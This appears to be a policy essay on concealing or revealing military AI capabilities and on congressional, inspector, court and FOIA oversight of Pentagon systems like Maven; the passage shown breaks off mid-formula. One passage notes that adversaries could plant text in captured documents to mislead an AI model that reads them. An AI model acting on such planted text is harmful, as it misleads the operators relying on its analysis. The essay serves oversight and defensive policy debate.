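The proposal most directly about secrecy concerns special access programs. The Pentagon would probably put weapons derived from advanced AI in these programs, and the most sensitive programs could be given waived status, which means that only a handful of members of Congress are informed. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon bar waived status for any AI-derived program, or that Congress forbid it by law for certain kinds of weapon. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use AI-derived weapons from these programs only in response to aggression. Its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the programs, could join talks with rivals.

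A ban on waivers would have few drawbacks and would improve accountability at home, since whole committees would hear about programs now disclosed only to their leaders. It is less clear what a foreign government would gain. The programs would stay secret, so Beijing could not check that the ban was being obeyed. It might be somewhat reassured that more legislators could object to a reckless plan, or leak it. But the ban would not cover the intelligence agencies' own restricted programs or a model that a company had kept to itself. A statute would be more convincing than a Pentagon policy, which the next Secretary could drop.

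The ban could also backfire. If a government announces special rules for AI-derived weapons, others may conclude that it has some or soon will. Patell and Guest raise this risk for both the ban and a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They think the ban's benefits probably outweigh the danger, because a new rule would be only weak evidence that the United States was close to a decisive advantage rather than a lesser weapon.

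Whether the ban would reduce a rival's fear depends on how strongly the rival already suspects that the weapon exists. Its fear is roughly the chance that the weapon exists multiplied by the chance that the United States would use it to trample. Suppose the ban lowers the chance of such use from 60% to 40%. If the rival was already 50% sure of the weapon and the announcement raises this to 60%, its fear falls from 30% to 24%. But if it had thought the weapon only 20% likely and now thinks it 50% likely, its fear rises from 12% to 20%. The ban therefore works best on a rival that is already suspicious. If the rival is not, Congress would do better to include AI in a general tightening of the rules for all waived programs, which would reveal much less about what the Pentagon is building.

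## The view that concealment is often harmless or stabilising

States have long hidden weapons, and most of this secrecy has not led to war. Some scholars and defence analysts therefore treat secrecy as an ordinary choice with advantages and disadvantages. They think a state can hide many weapons without alarming anyone, and can sometimes calm a dispute by revealing one.

### When a secret is worth telling

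In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will destroy all life on earth after any American nuclear attack. The machine works as designed, but it deters nobody because nobody else knows it exists. The Soviets could have revealed it without making it less effective. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that real governments face a harder problem, because some real weapons stop working once an enemy understands them.

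Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons that, unlike a new tank, can be countered once the enemy learns about them. For example, the United States has reportedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means, and North Korea could repair the flaws these methods exploit if it learned what they were. Such capabilities are hard to use as threats, because a rival won't fear a weapon it doesn't know about. A state that announces one faces Fearon's problem, since rivals won't believe the claim without a demonstration, and a demonstration would let them counter the weapon.

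Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal such things. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argued that a long peacetime competition can make it worthwhile, depending mainly on how unique the capability is and how well the rival could respond. One can write their rule roughly as

G > c · s · V.

Here G is the political gain from revealing the capability, V is its value in a war, s is the share of V that nothing else in the arsenal could replace, and c is the chance that the rival finds a counter in time. A state benefits from revealing the capability if G is larger than the expected loss of wartime value.

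In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to interfere with the Soviet command of nuclear forces, called CANOPY WING. Washington kept it secret because nothing else could do the same job and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. If we set both c and s at 0.9, values invented for illustration, revealing it would have removed 81% of its value. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Listening to those radios was useful but not unique, and changing them would have been expensive for a large and inflexible Soviet bureaucracy. With c and s both at 0.3, also invented values, revealing the ability to listen would have removed only 9% of its value.

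A government can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a counter. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach, and adds that extreme secrecy can weaken a weapon even in war, because its users never practise under realistic conditions. Green and Long found a similar problem in classified war games, where players without the right clearance hear only that some secret weapon, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exists and will work.

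### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The missiles initially had a short range, so the submarines had to cross the Atlantic to threaten American cities. The early Soviet nuclear submarines were loud, and the US Navy listened for them with arrays of microphones on the seabed. In July 1962, an array off Barbados detected one passing between Greenland and Britain, thousands of kilometres away, according to Owen Cote's history of the contest. American submarines sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol.

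In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, Long explained why the Navy hid this success. Tracking the submarines gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for a major war that it could hardly have got any other way. American officials also thought the Soviets could easily fix the problem once they understood it.

The Soviets found out anyway, from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer. They then changed their submarine force radically. From 1973 they deployed the Delta class, whose missiles could fly 3,500 to 4,500 miles. These submarines could threaten the United States from "bastions", waters near the Soviet coast where the rest of the Soviet fleet protected them. Walker's spying was probably not the only cause. U.S. Naval Institute (1985) also attributed the new submarines to changes in the American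 nuclear threat, and some of the design work may well have begun before the spying did.

The Americans spent years recovering part of what they had lost, and in the 1980s they talked about it much more openly. Admirals told Congress how they would hunt Soviet missile submarines in their bastions, and in January 1986 the Navy published the idea in its Maritime Strategy. By then American officials believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines however much Moscow knew. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the purpose of the disclosures was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks they were fairly effective.

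The change from hiding to showing was less sharp than this summary suggests. A memorandum accompanying the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines. Washington had been open about its intention to sink the submarines while hiding how well it could find them.

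The case is good evidence about when a government hides or reveals a capability, because American choices changed as the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence that revealing this capability worked. Brad Dismukes, who advised the Navy during the Cold War, told Filipoff in *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines* that the Soviets had planned for years to defend the bastions and carried on with that plan. The Akula, an attack submarine nearly as quiet as its American counterparts, was entering service just as the Navy published its strategy. American officials had therefore badly misjudged how well the Soviets could respond, which is one of the two things officials must estimate under the theory. Cote notes that almost all unclassified assessments doubted the Navy could have carried out its plan, so the American capability may have looked greater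 than it was.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Long thinks a government usually gains little by revealing a secret in a crisis. The rival may back down, fix every weakness it has seen, and return to the dispute two years later. Revealing the secret is worthwhile mainly if the government can make its gain permanent before then, for example by settling a border.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen et al., 2024), a CSIS report, is more optimistic. The team built a mathematical model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender, each unsure of the other's strength and resolve. They used a model because most states hide or exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record a poor sample. They found three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense.

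A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can reveal a weapon as a substitute for military pressure. Over Taiwan, for instance, the United States might test a new weapon instead of sending more aircraft carriers, but only if it really had a large advantage. When the two sides are about equal, a state can reveal a weapon to make a reckless rival reconsider. Jensen expects this to help most against leaders who feel they are losing and have started to gamble. A state can also reveal a weapon to compensate for a poor showing in another war. Russia has reason to do this because its losses in Ukraine have lowered other countries' opinion of its army.

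These situations cover states that are stronger than their rivals, about equal to them, or weaker than they used to seem, so nearly any government in a crisis could find one that fits. This makes the extra conditions important, which are that the rival must notice the weapon, understand what it means and change its plans. If each step has a 70% chance, all three happen only about a third of the time. Jensen warns that a mistimed reveal could cause escalation or give the rival time to develop a counter, and thinks American agencies currently coordinate too poorly to manage a reveal well.

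Jensen illustrates the findings with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so they remain largely untested. They are compatible with Long's view if the rival would need many years to counter the weapon, but are hardest to accept for a weakness the rival could repair in a week.

### Making a rival spend, or keeping it guessing

Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner who runs a defence think tank in Washington, wants governments to use disclosure more deliberately. In *Selective Disclosure* (2020), he worries that rivals who know nothing about American secret weapons may become overconfident and attack. The United States could correct that overconfidence by revealing some of these weapons, and could choose ones that would lead a rival to spend its money badly.

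The model is American bomber policy in the Cold War. The Soviet Union had long spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence, and American planners expected each new bomber to make it spend more on air defence and less on offensive weapons. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that the threat from American bombers had cost the Soviets the equivalent of more than $120 billion. Weinberger was defending an expensive bomber programme at the time, and the Soviets might have spent much of that money anyway.

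Like Green and Long, Mahnken considers how quickly a rival could counter a revealed capability, and at what cost. He also considers how quickly the revealing state could replace it with something better. This last criterion favours disclosure for commercial AI models, which their makers replace often. A government might safely describe what last year's model did for it if it is already using a better one.

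Some of Mahnken's suggestions are riskier. He proposes that states sometimes hint at weapons that do not exist, especially in sciences that few people understand well. AI would be an obvious choice, because outsiders find its limits hard to judge. But Iraq was secretive about weapons it mostly no longer had, which helped to bring on an invasion, and a bluff about superintelligence could frighten a rival far more than intended.

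Jake Chapman, who invests in young defence companies, thinks they reveal too much. In *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, Chapman (2025) complains that they publish videos and product plans from which China can estimate American forces years ahead. When the United States was clearly the strongest power, showing its strength was enough to deter rivals. Chapman prefers "deterrence by doubt" against an equal. A rival that expects to win on average may still hold back because disaster is possible.

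Whether concealment is stabilising depends on how a rival's leaders treat risk. Cautious leaders will avoid a gamble that might ruin them, but leaders who consider only the average outcome will not, and desperate ones may welcome it. Chapman proposes classifying new technology earlier and giving many more people security clearances, including founders and investors. That would help companies and officials work together, but voters would learn even less than they do now.

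### Which AI secrets lose their value

AI as a whole has no single place in Green and Long's scheme. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, finds a great deal of hype about AI transforming deterrence. AI is more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, because it works inside other systems. A program that sorts intercepted calls and a drone that steers itself could affect a rival's decisions in different ways.

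Lonergan doubts that states can deter each other from developing superintelligence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, partly because the red lines would be unclear. She thinks deterring a particular use of AI in a particular crisis is more feasible. Even then, a weapon's great speed makes a threat more believable but may also make it harder to promise that the attack will stop if the enemy gives in. Lonergan adds that AI is especially hard to demonstrate to a rival because it is secret and opaque. Her essay offers ideas for others to test, so it gives good reasons to distrust confident predictions but does not show that AI will leave deterrence unchanged.

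The clearest case for secrecy is an exploit, a method of breaking into a network through a particular software flaw. The network's owner might fix the flaw by changing a few lines of code. What the attacker loses depends on what else it has. If it has n exploits, each with an independent 50% chance of working when needed, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.5ⁿ.

If each exploit has a 50% chance of working, an attacker who has only one and reveals it is left with no chance of success. Revealing one of five lowers the chance that at least one will work only from about 97% to 94%. AI that finds flaws quickly therefore makes most of them less valuable, though Long expects the ability to reach networks cut off from the internet to remain rare.

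Revealing a general ability to find software flaws is much safer than revealing any one flaw. Anthropic could announce that Mythos was very good at finding flaws without listing the ones it had found. A rival that hears only the announcement still has to find its own weaknesses before it can patch them, which takes much longer than patching a flaw that has been disclosed.

A targeting system's thresholds also lose value once an enemy knows them, as in the earlier example of the trucks at a depot. The damage may not last, because the system's owner can quickly change the threshold, though lowering it would cause more false alarms. But the owner gains nothing by telling a rival the number, since no government will call off a war because the threshold is 20 trucks rather than 25.

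The system's overall performance is more likely than its thresholds to deter an enemy, and it is less risky to disclose. The Pentagon has already said how many targets Maven helped to strike in Iran, a figure that would not help an enemy hide a truck. A single overall error rate would probably be safe to publish too, but a breakdown by weather or camouflage would be much more useful to an enemy. The case for hiding thresholds is therefore strong, but it does not justify hiding the overall error rate from voters.

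A rival gains least from knowing a general model's overall ability. If the model is good at planning, translation and programming, there is no single weakness to exploit, and the rival's main response is to build or copy something similar, which can be a real drawback of disclosure. In *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated the risk that technology spreads. But a rival that can already buy the commercial version of a hosted model learns little from hearing how capable it is.

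A government's claim that a model only it can use is highly capable might sound like a bluff. The government could support the claim by publishing the model's proofs of hard theorems, or by using the model to find hundreds of flaws in civilian software and reporting them to the makers. Either would show general skill without revealing what the armed forces do with the model. The model's particular weaknesses should stay secret, because an enemy who knew which model was reading captured documents could plant text in them to mislead it.

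### When doubt deters and when it frightens

The main objection to this view is that uncertainty does not always make a rival cautious. A hidden weapon that deters one government might convince another to strike before it is too late. A small model shows what separates the two cases.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a chance h that the other side has a hidden system. If there is no such system, attacking is worth a more to the rival than waiting. If there is one, the attack goes worse by d. But waiting also turns out worse, by w, because the system leaves the rival exposed. The rival attacks if

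a > (d − w) · h.

A hidden defence mostly hurts attackers. If it can sink an invasion fleet but cannot threaten the rival at home, d might be 2 and w would be 0. A rival that would gain 0.5 by attacking an unprotected country then holds back once it believes there is more than a 25% chance that the defence exists. Chapman's argument works well in this case, and the defender does not have to prove that the system exists.

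If the hidden system could find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, waiting could leave the rival worse off by 4, while the system would make an attack worse by only 1. The rival has no wish to fight, so a is −1, and it attacks once its suspicion passes one third. The earlier model of hidden arming is the case in which d is zero, because in that model a war begun in time stops the programme before it can do any harm.

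If attacking would bring destruction through nuclear retaliation, a might be −10, and with the other numbers unchanged the rival would not attack even if it were certain the system existed. It would attack only if it thought it could escape retaliation, or expected to lose nearly everything by waiting.

The Cold War is partly reassuring about this. In an earlier article, Long and Green found that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts had believed. For some years, the United States could threaten the Soviet Union's second-strike forces without the Soviets knowing it. When the Soviets found out, they did not start a war, and they had time to build better missiles and move their submarines.

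A war in Europe would have left them much less time. In CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, retired Admiral Michael McDevitt described the disagreement among American planners. Some thought sinking Soviet missile submarines would persuade Moscow to end the war, while others thought Moscow would "use them rather than lose them". The political scientist Barry Posen, interviewed in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, thought the plan was needlessly escalatory. In August 1991 a Soviet submarine reportedly fired all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes. Dismukes took this as a message that attacking such a submarine would be pointless. The launch also shows how a frightened state may prepare to fire faster, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false.

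Whether a rival's doubt about a hidden system is stabilising depends on what the rival thinks the system threatens, whether the rival could remove the threat by striking, and how long it has to find another answer. Mahnken suggests making rivals worry about the security of their nuclear weapons, so that they spend less on conventional forces. That might work during a decade of peace, but it would be dangerous in a crisis.

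A rival cannot easily tell what a general AI model is being used for. The same model might repair software in the owner's air defences or look for weaknesses in the rival's nuclear command. A government that wants to deter through uncertainty would do best to stay vague about how its defences work but be specific about what it will not threaten, above all the rival's second-strike force. The rival would still need some way to verify those assurances.

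## What have overseers been able to learn?

Supporters of secrecy rely on people with clearances to check military AI for everyone else. The war with Iran tested that arrangement, because the military was using AI on a large scale and a strike on the first day killed more than a hundred children.

### Congress during the Iran war

In early March 2026, about a week into the war, neither leader of the House Armed Services Committee clearly understood how the military was using AI in it, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said Congress did not know enough to tell whether a person approved every strike. He said he already had enough to do and was "not looking for detail like that". Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed a lot more information and promised to press for classified briefings.

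Another Republican on the committee, Rob Wittman, told NOTUS that a human was always in the loop when the military used a weapon. He may well be right, since Pentagon officials say the same about Maven, but the chairman's answer suggests that the committee had not confirmed this itself.

Rogers has access to secret briefings and leads the committee that writes the House's defence bill, so classification did not stop him; he had other things to do. His remark weakens the claim that secrecy is the main obstacle. It weakens the opposing view at least as much, because the committees are the strongest check that supporters of secrecy can point to. The interviews took place early in the war, and members may have learned more later in closed sessions that they cannot discuss.

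In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the new AI contracts, having already written to him in March. She asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms, whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of choosing targets, how it checked those targets, and how it compared the accuracy of different companies' models. She requested answers by 20 July, in unclassified form where possible.

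It is unclear whether Hegseth replied to Warren. Officials have since touched on some of her questions in public. They confirmed that AI plays a part in targeting when they credited Maven with strikes in Iran. But when the Pentagon's technology chief compared the companies' models, he talked about their speed rather than their accuracy, which Warren had asked about.

### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

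Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and these acts contain most new law on military AI. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the main ones and checks their deadlines.

The broadest provision requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by its AI office, to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon must have used it on all its major AI systems by January 2028. The team must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of each important milestone, starting with its creation, which was due by 1 June 2026.

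That timetable is slow for this technology. The Pentagon expected to finish replacing Claude on classified networks by the end of September, so the model that worked with Maven in February would have been out of service for more than a year before its assessment was due. Congress also let the Pentagon set the standards and did not specify a level of performance that a system must reach.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition leaves out systems used purely for research and testing. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users, but a program that finds weaknesses in foreign networks for a team of 40 would not, even though its mistakes could be just as serious. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may be available to very few people, and they want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will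 assess those systems.

A separate provision requires a steering committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or money of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before the report is due. The Pentagon was supposed to create the committee by 1 April. By the end of June there was no public sign that it had, but the law does not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked for a briefing on the committee.

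The act's best-designed duty applies when the Pentagon waives the reviews that its own directive requires for autonomous weapons. It must tell the defence committees within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

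The waiver rule works because a waiver is a definite event with a date and a signature. But the rule does not cover software like Maven, so Congress would have learned nothing from it about how the military used AI to choose targets in Iran.

### Inspectors, auditors and testers

On 10 February 2026, 18 days before the war began, the Department of War's Office of Inspector General (OIG) issued a classified report on how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, was integrating Maven. The public entry for the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026), shows that inspectors made one recommendation and that it is still open. The recommendation is also classified.

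This entry is the best evidence that cleared inspectors do examine important systems. They reviewed Maven before its largest test and recommended an improvement. But outsiders cannot tell whether the recommendation concerned paperwork or the kind of gap between systems that contributed to the attack on the school at Minab, where an analyst's note was in one system and the target list was in another.

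The next report by number, Department of Defense OIG's *Management Advisory* (2026), is also classified, but its title says that the Pentagon "should standardize terminology for targeting" and adopt other good practices. Presumably, some parts of the military were using targeting terms differently, though the title does not show whether this ever affected a strike. Later in 2026, the inspector general opened a follow-up evaluation, and the memo announcing it, DoD OIG (2026), listed the Maven report among the office's earlier work.

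Unclassified audits let outsiders see oversight at work. The inspector general examined Advana, a platform that gathers data from 437 of the Pentagon's systems for analysis, and found that the AI office lacked several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the auditors warned of operational and security risks. These controls matter because analysts and AI models can only be as reliable as the data that reaches them, and the error at Minab began with a bad record.

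The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the Pentagon's list of its AI projects. GAO (2022) made seven recommendations, including that the Pentagon plan how to complete the list, and the Pentagon accepted all of them. The list matters because inspectors cannot ask for test results from a system they don't know exists. GAO issued the full report as a sensitive document and then published a version with some information removed, which shows that some findings on this subject can be made public.

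GAO has also examined 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, it recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons from each purchase for others to use, and the Pentagon agreed.

The Pentagon can agree to a recommendation without carrying it out. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 79 priority recommendations in May 2025, on subjects from readiness to fraud, and had carried out 17 of them (about 22%) by the following summer. That figure covers the whole department, so its record on AI could be better or worse. GAO cannot force the Pentagon to act, so it depends on Congress to impose consequences.

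The inspectors and testers have also lost people. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that tests major weapons in realistic conditions to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

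Meanwhile there is much more to test. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, asked whether the Pentagon can still evaluate AI before using it, and cited a claim by Project Maven that it can now speed up targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. Suppose an inspector wanted to review just one in a hundred of those, at an hour each. That would take

5,000 × 0.01 × 1 hour = 50 hours

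of work for every day of fighting. Inspectors could manage this with a dedicated team of six or seven, but not as an extra task for an office that also has to test ships and aircraft.

### What courts and requesters can get

People who request records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if an agency refuses, but the agency may withhold properly classified records. Sometimes it will neither confirm nor deny that such records exist, which is known as a Glomar response.

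An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has records on a programme, but it can lose the right to do so when officials discuss the programme in public. The CIA gave this response to a request for records about drone strikes. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it because President Obama and other officials had discussed the strikes publicly. The CIA then had to acknowledge that it held such records, but the courts let it continue withholding them. Officials often praise Maven, so a requester could probably force the Pentagon to admit that it has records on the programme, but would still have difficulty getting to read them.

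Requests for records on military AI have mostly revealed little about how it is used. In 2019 the Pentagon told The Intercept that it had found about 5,000 pages on Google's work for Project Maven, and withheld all of them. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued for studies and plans on the National Security Agency's use of AI. The most successful case was against an advisory body, the National Security Commission on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it, and in 2019 and 2020 a judge ruled that the commission had to answer requests for records and open its meetings. As a result, the public learned a good deal about the advice officials were getting, but not about what the armed forces did with AI.

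People harmed by a secret system face another barrier, the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the modern version in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the justices accepted its claim of privilege without reading the report.

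The report became public decades later and contained little about the secret equipment. It described an engine fire and a failure to carry out required maintenance, so most of what the widows had needed to know about the crash had nothing to do with the plane's secrets. The same could be true in an investigation of an AI-assisted strike. The date on an old database entry probably does not need to be secret, even if the method for recognising missile launchers does.

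Anthropic's lawsuits have revealed more about military AI than any of these requests, but the judges did not have to decide whether any particular strike was lawful.

Even unclassified information has become harder to get. By late November 2026, the leadership page on the Super Intelligence Office's website named only Cameron Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, although earlier versions had listed more staff. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who directs Maven. An anonymous source said Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer did.

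The argument for protecting weapons from an enemy hardly applies here. Names can help foreign spies choose whom to approach, but the office still publishes the names of its two most senior officials, who are likely targets. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that the leadership of a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Anyone investigating why Maven recommended the school at Minab would want to start with the person in charge of the programme.

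### A secret court that found the fault

The strongest argument for secret oversight comes from surveillance. In 2011 the National Security Agency told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it had been collecting some internet traffic in a way the judges had not understood when they approved it. Along with the foreign messages it wanted, the agency was picking up tens of thousands of messages a year between people inside the United States. In October Judge John Bates ruled that part of the programme violated the Constitution. The agency changed its procedures within weeks and later deleted the data collected under the old ones.

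Only a body with clearances could have done this, because the public did not know the programme worked that way and an ordinary court would have struggled to examine it. When the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the same kind of collection in open court, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 on state secrets grounds.

But the court learned of the problem from the agency itself, and Bates complained that the government had misdescribed its surveillance for the third time in less than three years. The public could read his opinion only in August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks and a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Secret oversight worked here because the programme needed a judge's approval every year, and the judge could refuse. Nobody outside the Pentagon has to renew Maven in that way. Congress approves its budget, but as the chairman's remarks in March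 show, it can do so without asking how the system is being used.

### Britain's committees

Britain gives most of this work to its Intelligence and Security Committee, nine members of Parliament who may read secret files about the intelligence agencies. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The committee read the intelligence on Khan and agreed in a 2017 report that he was a serious threat. But the government would not show it the advice ministers received before authorising the strike, so the committee could not judge how they had decided.

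If software had suggested Khan as a target, ministers would probably have learned of it from that advice. The British committee also lacks Congress's power over the budget, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports. Even so, the committee published a report on a single strike within two years, although its members had seen secret material.

Other British committees work mainly from public evidence. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons heard from officers, lawyers and engineers, and recommended that the government adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined. An open inquiry can expose weak policy, but it cannot establish which systems the forces are using.

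### The bills and their status

At a hearing in March 2026, Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials that AI companies had published safety frameworks for advanced AI but that Congress had set no clear legal framework for its use in lethal operations. Members of Congress have since proposed several legal frameworks. Any that become law will probably be part of the annual defence act, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961.

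The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House draft is less detailed but would require the Pentagon to write procedures for identifying which commander authorised and supervised a use of force involving AI. Negotiators may have altered or dropped any of these provisions.

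The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defense authorization bill on 8 December. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reports that it runs to 4,110 pages and that the two chambers still disagreed that evening about how to pass it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation. The contents list of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a section on the deputy directors of the weapons-testing office and the availability of its annual reports, so Congress has at least noticed that office's troubles.

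| Measure | Who would learn what | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Defence committees: progress on assessing AI systems, and waivers for autonomous weapons | Law since December 2025 |
| Fiscal 2027 defence act | In the Senate committee's draft, investigators: targeting records and near misses | House passed its version on 22 July; negotiated text released, final votes still to come |
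| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Defence committees: notice of high-risk uses; investigators: logs | Introduced on 2 June and referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which built its draft mainly on another bill |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | The Pentagon: security failures and worrying behaviour at AI companies | Proposed in the Senate by early October |
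| Foushee amendment | The public: a summary of the risks of the Pentagon's AI | Offered to the House defence bill in June |
| Deeks's framework statute | Congress: notice of risky uses of AI | A scholar's proposal |

### Notices to Congress

Ashley Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework statute for high-risk AI, with notices modelled partly on those for covert action. The president must approve a covert operation in writing and normally inform the intelligence committees before it begins. A similar rule for Maven would have given Rogers a document describing what the system did and who had approved its use in Iran. He could have learned from it in a few minutes whether the rules required a person to approve each strike. He would not have learned from it that the record on the school was out of date, because nobody who signed the document would have known.

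Notices would be more useful if particular incidents triggered them, but Congress would have to choose the trigger carefully. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven helped American forces find a vehicle. A survivor said the men inside were farm workers, but the Pentagon rejected that claim. It would therefore have sent Congress nothing under a law that required reports only when AI contributed to confirmed civilian deaths. If the law had also covered credible allegations, Congress could have known about Maven's role years before the public did.

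The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced as S. 4656, avoids some of these problems by covering decision-support systems. It lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the high-consequence uses of AI. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such use in writing, after testing and legal review. The Pentagon would also have to document the known ways the system can fail.

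The bill's rules on notifying Congress are weaker than its rules on approval. The Pentagon would have to tell the defence committees 15 days before it first deploys a category of high-consequence AI, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Software that recommends targets is one category, so under the bill Congress might have received a single notice about it, years before the war with Iran, and none when the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models. A short amendment could fix this by requiring a new notice whenever the underlying model changes.

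For an investigation like the one into Minab, the bill's most valuable requirement is to keep logs good enough for "oversight, investigation, and after-action review". A log of what appeared on the screen would show whether officials ignored warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources said, or never saw any. The bill would also require the Pentagon to identify an accountable decision-maker or chain of decision-makers for each high-consequence system, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026).

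The bill might still have missed the chatbot that wrongly linked a Chinese ship to nuclear weapons parts. The bill's approval process suits software that the Pentagon buys for targeting, but an analyst can ask a general chatbot approved for summarising documents the same kind of question without a senior official's approval. The Senate committee's repository would be more likely to record that case, because it collects near misses after they happen, whatever the software was meant for. The repository would work only if the people who nearly made the mistake reported it.

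### What companies would have to report

Banks and Gillibrand's bipartisan bill of October 2026 concerns what the Pentagon knows about its suppliers. Companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to disclose who can reach their models' weights and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would also have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour in their models within seven days. These details come from *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

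When hackers used Claude for espionage in 2025, Anthropic voluntarily published an account of it. Under the bill, a large supplier would probably have to tell the Pentagon about such an incident even if it preferred to stay silent. S. 4656 sets similar deadlines and would give the Pentagon seven days to pass each report on to Congress.

Companies would not have reported the Minab attack or the near miss with the ship, since suppliers often cannot see what happens to their models on classified networks. The October bill is a sensible response to company secrecy, but it would mainly inform the Pentagon, and voters and judges would learn little from it directly.

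### Independent assessors with clearances

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed independent checks on the government's secret tests of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard for those tests and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside government can catch a mistake. Liu would have the Pentagon appoint research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not take money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision.

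Liu's proposal covers tests of how well models can hack, but the same centres could examine a targeting system. At Minab, a test of the vision software alone would have found nothing wrong, because the software was not the source of the error. A useful test would take a sample of targets from the database and compare each with a recent satellite image. If a fraction s of the records are badly out of date, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

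1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

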